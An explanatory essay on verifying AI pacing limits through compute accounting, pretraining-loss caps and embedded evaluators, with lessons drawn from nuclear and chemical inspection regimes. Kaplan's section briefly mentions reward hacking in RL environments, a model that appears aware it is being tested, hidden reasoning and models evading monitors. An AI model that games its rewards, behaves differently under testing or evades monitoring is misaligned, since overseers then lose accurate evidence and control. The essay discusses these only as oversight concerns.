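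The report would also describe about 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used, so that outsiders could judge whether the company sorts its work fairly. If none of the 30 turned out to be mislabeled, the sampling formula used earlier for network records would give 95% confidence that no more than about 10% of the category's compute was mislabeled. For the pacing company in the example, the category can be at most 29% of all compute, so up to about 3% of the total might be mislabeled. Repeating the sample every two weeks would tighten the limit, but only if the descriptions are truthful.

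Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat. They worry most about compute missing from the company's records and capabilities work under another label. Both can happen without a deliberate lie, because employees under pressure to meet a target tend to resolve doubtful cases in their own favor. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to state explicitly that they do neither, and to publish the reports where false statements carry penalties, such as in financial disclosures.

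They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. This figure is a forecast, not a rate measured in an audit. If it means 6% of total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, nearly a third more than it claimed. That is still far below the 66% in the unpaced example, so a policy meant to slow the whole field might tolerate the gap.

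A 6% gap in the accounts would be too large for a cap on training runs. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips. At 40% utilization, those chips could perform 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough for seven runs at a cap of 10^26. Auditors would therefore need much tighter accounts for the training cap than for the research cap, even though the research cap requires them to read more.

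### What Anthropic published and what METR saw

Some of this reporting has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic expects the figures to change if companies coordinate on pacing. It also plans to let evaluators from several organizations monitor the figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Until those evaluators start monitoring, the compute allocation is self-reported.

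METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, has already looked closely inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

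METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The arrangement protected Anthropic's secrets from competitors but not from the evaluators. A sealed system would protect them from both, but evaluators could get answers only to questions programmed in advance.

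Readers could not see the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible readings, so they had to trust METR's interpretation. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli thinks the share is below 50%, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips as they become more productive, and the extra chips also speed up progress. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the redacted evidence.

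Tadepalli's argument also supports limits on research compute. It uses a model in which progress in AI software depends on research labor, human or AI, and on the compute available for experiments:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a company cut research from 66% of its compute to 20%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, and labor stayed the same, progress would fall to about 58% of its former rate. The real effect might be larger, because the cut would probably also reduce the labor supplied by AI systems that do research, which run on chips too.

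Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators inside a company can remain independent. The government requires banks to accept supervisors and backs them with large fines, but evaluators whom a company invites have no such backing. If they earn much less than the employees they work beside, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, the money will come from people invested in it. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. A government mandate and public funding would answer part of this criticism, but they would not help outsiders interpret evidence they can't see.

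### A limit on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limiting a property of the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each token, the tester notes the probability, p, that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss over N tokens is

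loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is the same measurement expressed as e^loss. This model's perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects surprising new abilities to appear when the loss of OpenAI's models falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He suggests that developers promise not to cross limits based on loss and other measurements until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone for that progress is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

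Such a limit might apply soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on the debate. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 in about eleven weeks.

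An inspector enforcing a loss limit appears to need only the pretrained model, some text that the developer has not trained on, and the model's score on that text. A sealed system could run the test and release only the score, and nobody would have to know how many chips or operations the training took. The test can also take place before reinforcement learning, so it gives an earlier warning than tests of the finished model.

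Comparing companies is harder because OpenAI measured its models on its own code, while Anthropic used different text. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) adds that Anthropic's software splits words into more tokens, which lowers the loss per token. If a model gives a one-token word a probability of one quarter, its loss is 1.39. If the same word is split into two tokens, each with a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 per token, though the model predicts the word no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*) think a third party could easily prepare a shared set of text.

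They worry more that developers could make a capable model score badly on purpose. To guard against this, auditors might have to read the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Even then, auditors might not agree on what counted as cheating, since a company can have legitimate reasons to train a model in an unusual way. Checking the single number would then require much of the same access as checking a research cap.

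### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One is that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports these figures from his article, in which the capability score is an Anthropic index that combines many tests:

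| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher. (The losses of the Claude and OpenAI models are not comparable with each other, and Anthropic tested its own models under more favorable conditions than OpenAI's.)

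Kaplan also objects that a high loss does a developer almost no harm. Customers pay for what the finished model can do, and several ordinary training choices can worsen the loss without weakening that model. To score badly on a test of the finished model's abilities, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and he thinks auditors would more easily catch the lie.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase scores. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the weakest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the strongest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary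 because Fable 5.2 also seemed the most aware that it was being tested. He accepts that stronger pretraining may let models do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it, but he expects the AI that monitors them to improve as well.

Larsen and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning alone might make today's models much more capable. They therefore consider a loss limit incomplete but still useful, and would support one with a reasonable third party as judge. They would prefer to limit the development of new training algorithms too, because otherwise unused discoveries would accumulate under the loss limit.

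Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Embedded evaluators would have access to unreleased models. Inspectors would need to learn more facts than under any of the single limits, and many of those facts exist only inside the company.

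### Fewer facts or a closer look

Anthropic's figures also weaken the case for a cap on operations. Kaplan writes that recent gains in capability have come mostly from algorithmic progress, or better ways of training, rather than from more computation. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a cap at that level would have allowed them. Kaplan thinks a developer with no internal limits on its research could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

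One answer is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended since June that laws on large developers use a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the change to add more of its own models than of most competitors' models. Under a compute cap, a lower threshold would also require more random chip inspections, and better algorithms would in time make it less effective, as they did the old one.

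The argument for staying with a cap on operations is that both sides can know in advance what the rule forbids and what evidence will settle a dispute. No one has to decide whether a project was research, or whether a model scored badly by accident. Those decisions are difficult even when a company has invited the evaluator, and under a cap on research compute or capability, the United States and China would have to make them about each other's most valuable secrets.

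People who favor closer access reply that a rule is of little use if the models it was meant to restrict can comply with it. Embedded evaluators can also notice dangers that nobody thought to include in an agreement, such as a model that has begun to evade its monitors. Anthropic has accepted embedded evaluators voluntarily, so companies may find them more tolerable than the designers of sealed systems assume, at least when the evaluators come from the company's own country and the company controls what becomes public.

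The choice is less stark for limits that cover more than one run. Kaplan's claim is about the operations in a single training run, and he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A cap on the combined speed of all a company's chips, which inspectors can check by counting the chips, would therefore restrain research as well as training. But it would also limit how many customers the company could serve, a limit that neither Anthropic nor the AI Futures Project is proposing.

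## Nuclear and chemical inspection rules that limit what inspectors may learn

Treaties already require nuclear and chemical inspectors to request only the information they need. Their experience is the best available evidence on whether a compute agreement could include such a rule.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that people who apply nuclear history to AI often mix up two jobs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that a country's civilian nuclear program stays civilian. Arms control inspectors check that rival states keep to limits on their weapons. A compute cap agreed between the United States and China would involve both jobs, because inspectors would have to account for a large and mostly legitimate industry while each side suspected the other of spying.

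### The minimum-information rule in nuclear safeguards

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to acquire them, and each signs an agreement that lets the IAEA check that it keeps this promise. The template for these agreements, IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, allows the agency to require "only the minimum amount of information and data" consistent with its responsibilities. The agency's 1968 rules, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), already contained a similar limit for reviews of a plant's design.

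An inspector and a plant manager could argue forever about what "minimum" means. The 1972 template narrows the argument by stating an exclusive purpose, which is to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The main method is bookkeeping. The agency divides a country's nuclear sites into accounting areas, and for each area it calculates:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

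The agency's technical conclusion is this figure with its margin of error, which inspectors can reach without learning how a factory makes its fuel so cheaply. If one step in the process is commercially sensitive, the state can ask for a separate accounting area around that step, so that inspectors can concentrate on what enters and leaves.

The template also lists the design information a state must provide, such as a plant's capacity, its layout and the route material takes through it. Inspectors can study sensitive drawings at the site instead of taking copies away. On routine visits they may go only to agreed "strategic points" and look only at agreed records. Their time is also limited, for a reactor to one sixth of a person-year, or 50 inspector-days, each year.

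The state and the agency agree in advance on what information is necessary. If the agency later finds its information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, with access to more places or records. A disagreement about that request can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which consists of member states, and then to three arbitrators. In urgent cases, the Board can tell the state to act before the arbitrators decide.

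Arbitration would be too slow for a compute cap. Each party has 30 days just to name an arbitrator. In that time, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization could perform 10^26 FLOP.

### Iraq's undeclared program

Iraq had an agreement of this type. Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and accounted for all of it. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working to enrich uranium for a weapon, partly in other buildings at the same site. Coe and Vaynman (2019) write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq also hid the extent of this work from the United States and came very close to acquiring nuclear weapons. Inspectors discovered how large the program was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to give them much wider access.

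The minimum-information rule was probably not the main reason inspectors missed Iraq's undeclared nuclear work. More records on the declared material would not have led them to the buildings where that work took place. Iraq's safeguards agreement covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, and allowed special inspections. But routine access was limited to the strategic points, and because the accounts for declared material balanced, the IAEA had little reason to ask for more access.

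In May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which was meant to provide assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones. States that accept it describe all aspects of their nuclear fuel cycle and give inspectors broader access. The agency may not routinely verify this extra information, and states can still protect commercial secrets during visits. The Protocol therefore kept the principle of minimum information, but the minimum is larger because it also covers undeclared activities.

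A few years earlier, a narrow measurement had led to escalation in North Korea. Samples of the country's declared plutonium did not match its account of how it had produced the material, so in 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had good grounds for their request but could not use the agreement to gain access to the sites.

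### Managed access at chemical plants

Chemical inspections are in some ways closer to what AI companies would face, because inspectors enter private factories that hold trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check that states destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* has its own minimum-information rule and controls what inspectors do with information more tightly than the nuclear template does. Inspectors may not record information unrelated to compliance that they come across by chance. Their reports may contain only relevant facts, and sensitive photographs and plans can stay locked up at the plant. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

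Under OPCW guidance (2008), the sensitivity of information depends on the damage its disclosure could cause and the advantage it could give somebody else. The second test would matter for compute records, because chip-hour figures that seem harmless for a company to disclose could still help its rivals.

Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host identify and protect equipment, documents or areas that are sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, but the host must still demonstrate that it is complying. In a challenge inspection, which one member can request when it suspects another of a violation, the host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask inspectors to pick a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It can also limit a chemical test to substances on the Convention's lists, so that the result shows whether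 a nerve agent is present without revealing what the factory makes. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

Inspectors and the inspected state therefore first negotiate on site what is necessary, and the OPCW's Executive Council, made up of member states, later reviews the result. The Council can also stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours if three quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. A separate commission handles disputes in which a state claims that the OPCW has leaked its secrets.

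The routine part of the system has worked well. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared, finishing in the United States in July 2023. But no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though OPCW investigators found that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to request one when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. Managed access has therefore never been tested in the hardest case, a visit to a site whose owner is hiding a weapon.

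### Checking a warhead without revealing its design

The problem is more extreme for a treaty that requires states to dismantle nuclear warheads. Inspectors need to know that an object is a real warhead, but the radiation measurements that would prove it also reveal how the warhead works.

The usual proposal is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurement and shows only a green or red light. The host has to trust that the device does not secretly store the data, and the inspector has to trust that it does not show green for everything. Glaser, Barak and Goldston write in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspections much more complex and are difficult to certify and authenticate.

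The same three researchers proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The method compares a test object with a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine, which Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) calls a "golden warhead". It works in six steps:

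1. Both sides agree on a target count, such as 5,000, for every position on a detector.
2. The host works out how many neutrons will pass through the genuine warhead and reach each position. If it expects 1,800 at one position, it secretly loads 3,200 counts there in advance.
3. The host prepares at least two detectors in this way.
4. The inspector chooses at random which detector to use with the genuine warhead and which with the test object.
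5. A machine sends neutrons through each object, and the detector adds the new counts to those already loaded.
6. The inspector reads the totals. If the objects match, every position shows about 5,000, whatever the design of the warhead.

If the host has removed some material from the test object, so that 2,200 neutrons get through instead of 1,800, that position will show about 5,400 counts. Random variation is about 71 counts (the square root of 5,000), so an excess of 400 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

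If a dishonest host loads one detector to suit a fake warhead, the inspector has an even chance of pairing that detector with the genuine warhead, which would expose the trick. The host's chance of escaping detection through n rounds is (1/2)^n, or about 3% after five. Slides by Glaser (2015) describe this as 95% confidence.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated that detectors with no electronics could be used to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

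In their review *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories point out that the method shows only that objects match. Unless the inspector has good reason to trust a reference object, the objects could all match because they are all empty containers. Measurements may also take hours, so inspectors cannot repeat them as freely as a computer repeats a cryptographic test.

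A failed measurement can also reveal an honest host's secrets. If an object is slightly misaligned, its edges may appear in the image. If the neutron source doesn't switch on, the detector shows the secret counts exactly as the host loaded them. Small alignment errors could even leak information gradually over a series of passed tests.

### What carries over to chips

Comparing digital files is easier than comparing warheads, because two copies can match exactly and a computer can repeat the test with little computation. For a list of approved AI models, the hash of the approved weights is the reference, equivalent to the golden warhead. A compute cap has no such reference, because inspectors need to establish an amount of compute rather than a match.

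Never recording the secret is more useful for a compute cap. If a power meter is too coarse to capture a user's prompt, nobody has to trust a promise to delete the prompt. Zero-knowledge proofs for AI models serve the same purpose in software.

| Existing practice | Equivalent under a compute cap | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing accounts of nuclear material | Comparing available chip-hours with declared work | Inspectors can weigh uranium again later, but a finished calculation leaves only records |
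| Checking the design of a nuclear plant | Looking for hidden rooms that could hold chips, as Baker and colleagues suggest | Operators can divide training among many small sites |
| Testing only for listed chemicals | A sealed device that reports only "training" or "inference" | A chemical's signature stays the same, but training methods change |
| Logging off computers before a visit | None | The computers are what the inspectors have come to check |
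| Comparing a warhead with a trusted one | Matching a model's weights with an approved hash | A match does not show how many operations the training took |

The first row is the most important. A nuclear inspector who misses a visit can measure the stock on the next one, but a compute inspector who wasn't monitoring the chips last month has to rely on records. The agreement therefore has to specify those records before the computation takes place.

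Andersson Sundén and colleagues name three other differences. Sarin has no civilian use, while the same AI chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. AI methods change every 6 to 24 months, but the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 largely still work. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while some senior AI engineers earn $500,000 to $3 million. The first difference matters less for a plain cap than for a ban on dangerous models, because a cap limits operations whatever their purpose. The other two would affect any AI inspectorate.

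*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that AI research appears harder to detect than the activities earlier treaties restricted. Only chips and data centers leave much physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips. This is another reason to prefer a cap on large training runs to rules about research, since inspectors can look for the data centers.

### Why access that reassures also exposes

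Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because two requirements conflict. Inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more access than this limit allows.

Their model treats the first requirement as a minimum chance of detection, *t*. Leaving out a small discount for delay, cheating does not pay if:

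*t* ≥ ((*pG* − *k*) / *S* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds within a given period, *G* is how much better off the cheater would be if it succeeded than if it were caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the most the other side can offer for compliance. The cheater loses that reward if inspectors detect a failed effort, or if the effort succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known.

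With invented values of 20% for *p*, 10 for *G*, 0.5 for *k* and 3 for *S*, inspectors need a 37.5% chance of detecting the attempt. If *G* rises to 14, they need a 71% chance. A state that expected a secret training run to give it a lasting lead would have a very high *G*, so its rival would demand much closer inspection.

The second requirement sets a maximum on what inspectors may learn, which depends on what other secrets are kept at the site. Inspectors learn little about a country's wider defenses from reactors and enrichment plants, but a lot from military bases. Similarly, a country might tolerate more inspection of a data center that serves only commercial customers than of one that also processes intelligence.

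Iraq after 1991 is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of the conflict. To be sure that Iraq had given up its weapons, inspectors needed to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programs and also protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue that without this conflict Iraq could have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened, though nobody can test that claim.

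The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that better inspection design can help. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. The two sides settled for intrusive inspections at fewer places. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

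Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were domestic and international politics, although technology also imposed limits. Coe and Vaynman, responding to earlier versions of this view, argue that domestic politics becomes difficult because each side refuses the access that the other side's hawks demand. If they are right, sealed devices and coarse meters could make a compute agreement politically easier, whereas on Panda's view the devices might work perfectly and still not lead to an agreement.

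### Three inspections or seven

A dispute from 1963 supports parts of both views. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven.

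Each number reflected how much doubt and how much spying a government was willing to accept, not a scientific calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks.

Daley applies this history to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. He expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying would lead each side to restrict access, leaving doubts about compliance. Domestic opponents would use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which would increase the fear of spying.

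Better AI can extract more from the same data. A series of compute totals might reveal how often a company runs experiments, and records of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. Governments would also have to consider what future AI systems could infer from records stored today, which is a strong reason to delete even figures that look harmless.

Daley's first remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can verify what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody has shown that this is possible against a hostile state. His second remedy is to have a trusted panel test possible ways of cheating, so that opponents cannot reject the agreement over any trick they can imagine. The parties would also have to decide how large a hidden run the system must detect, how reliably and how soon. Otherwise critics can always demand more inspections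 than the agreement provides, such as seven instead of three.

Daley predicts this circle but has not measured it, and the INF negotiators escaped a similar one by narrowing their demands. He also doubts that a training threshold can last, since models can gain new abilities by using more computation on each answer, without new training.

### Who carries out inspections

The limits on what inspectors may learn matter most when the inspectors work for a rival. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of 99 verification mechanisms from arms control agreements made between 1959 and 2015, which several teams analyzed in April 2026. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms from two-party agreements. In agreements with more parties, the parties inspected each other in 53% of the mechanisms,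 new bodies created by the treaty did the inspecting in 26%, and existing organizations did it in the other 21%.

International bodies were also responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, although they ran only 21% of the mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that these bodies used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other.

These figures describe what negotiators wrote down without measuring whether it worked, and the sample of 13 is small. They suggest that an American–Chinese cap would probably begin with each side inspecting the other, the arrangement with the greatest risk of spying. An international body might be easier to bind with secrecy rules, but one side can infiltrate such a body, as happened in Iraq.

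Because states are reluctant to accuse one another, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend that unusual compute readings trigger an inspection automatically. An automatic trigger would also make it harder for an inspectorate to invent a suspicion, if the parties agreed in advance what counts as unusual.

### What a compute clause would need

The nuclear and chemical texts suggest that limiting inspectors to the "minimum" information works only alongside other provisions. A compute agreement would have to state why inspectors collect information, list the facts they may learn, and specify what evidence allows them to go beyond the list. It would also have to limit how the information is stored and reused, and appoint somebody to rule on what is necessary.

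European privacy law is more flexible. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of processing. An organization has to justify each kind of data by its purpose, rather than follow a list of permitted facts, and regulators and courts can disagree with its justification. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against Meta that a company may not use all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data.

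The word "adequate" is a useful addition for inspectors because it means a regime can fail the test by collecting too little information for its purpose, as well as by collecting too much. On that view, checking only invoices would be inadequate if a company had far more chips than it needed for its declared work.

However, the GDPR's test, like the similar wording in Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, depends on courts that everyone involved has to obey. The United States and China have no such court, so they would do better to agree on a list of facts for ordinary inspections and apply the GDPR's test only to requests for other facts.

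Reuse of inspection information may be the hardest part to negotiate. The IAEA's template forbids the agency to pass information from inspections to any state, apart from narrow exceptions for its Board. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would instead have its technical body give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including monitoring data and inspection results, to support their own verification. This would help each government detect cheating by the other, but both would also receive detailed information about every other member's chips.

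### An illustrative clause

The following example clause is for a cap of 10^26 FLOP on the training of any one model. It does not come from a treaty or an official proposal.

> The inspectorate may collect information only to determine whether an operator has exceeded the cap. It may learn the number, type and location of the operator's chips, their hours of use and number format, an upper bound on the operations used for training, which runs contributed to the same model, and how much chip time went to each declared kind of work other than training. A sealed device may examine other material if it reports only these facts. If these facts leave a breach possible, the inspectorate shall ask the operator to explain. If the doubt remains, it may request further information or access, but it shall state its evidence and show that nothing less intrusive would resolve the doubt. A panel of three,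 appointed in advance, shall rule on any disputed request within seven days, and the operator shall preserve the relevant records until then. If the operator refuses a request that the panel has approved, the inspectorate shall report that it cannot confirm compliance. The inspectorate shall give governments only its conclusions and shall use the information for no other purpose. After two years it shall delete everything except the total for each run and the links between runs, unless a dispute is still open. The parties shall review the list of facts the inspectorate may learn every year, and only they may change it.

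Suppose somebody invents a training method that the list does not cover. The software makes small random changes to the weights, runs the model and keeps the changes that help, instead of calculating how to improve each weight. This needs only forward passes, so electrical sensors might classify it as inference.

The clause could still catch it. Suppose an operator's 100,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. The operator declares 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training, and the text it sent to customers accounts for another 9 × 10^26. That leaves well over 2 × 10^26 FLOP unexplained, more than twice the cap, so the inspectorate can ask for an explanation. The list works here because it covers how the chips were used, not just signs of a familiar training method.

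The clause would fail if the new method did not change the weights. A company might make a model more capable by having it build a very large library of worked solutions, which it consults when answering customers. If the agreement defines training as changing the weights, it would permit this no matter how much computation the company used. More access for inspectors would not help, because they would only confirm that the company was within the rules. The parties would have to change what the cap covers and then decide which extra facts inspectors need. A yearly review might be too slow, since methods can change in six months.

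An inspectorate that wants more information might, for example, request all training code to follow progress in algorithms. Paragraph 1 rules this out, since progress in algorithms does not show whether anyone has exceeded the cap.

The inspectorate might also treat every small discrepancy as suspicious, though some are inevitable. The H100-hours left over from training Llama 3.1 405B could have raised its total only to about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, far below the cap of 10^26, so paragraph 3 would not allow further questions. If Meta had declared 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same leftover hours could have taken the total past the cap, and the inspectorate would have had good reason to ask about them.

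The remaining risk is that the data will be reused. Records of chip-hours would be valuable to an intelligence agency planning sanctions, or to officials who later wanted to limit AI research as well as training. Paragraph 5 forbids both uses, but compliance is hard to check once the data exist. The parties could also amend the clause, and the companies whose records they held would have no veto. Operators would be safer if the devices discarded unnecessary detail as soon as they took a measurement, because that detail would no longer exist if the clause were later amended.
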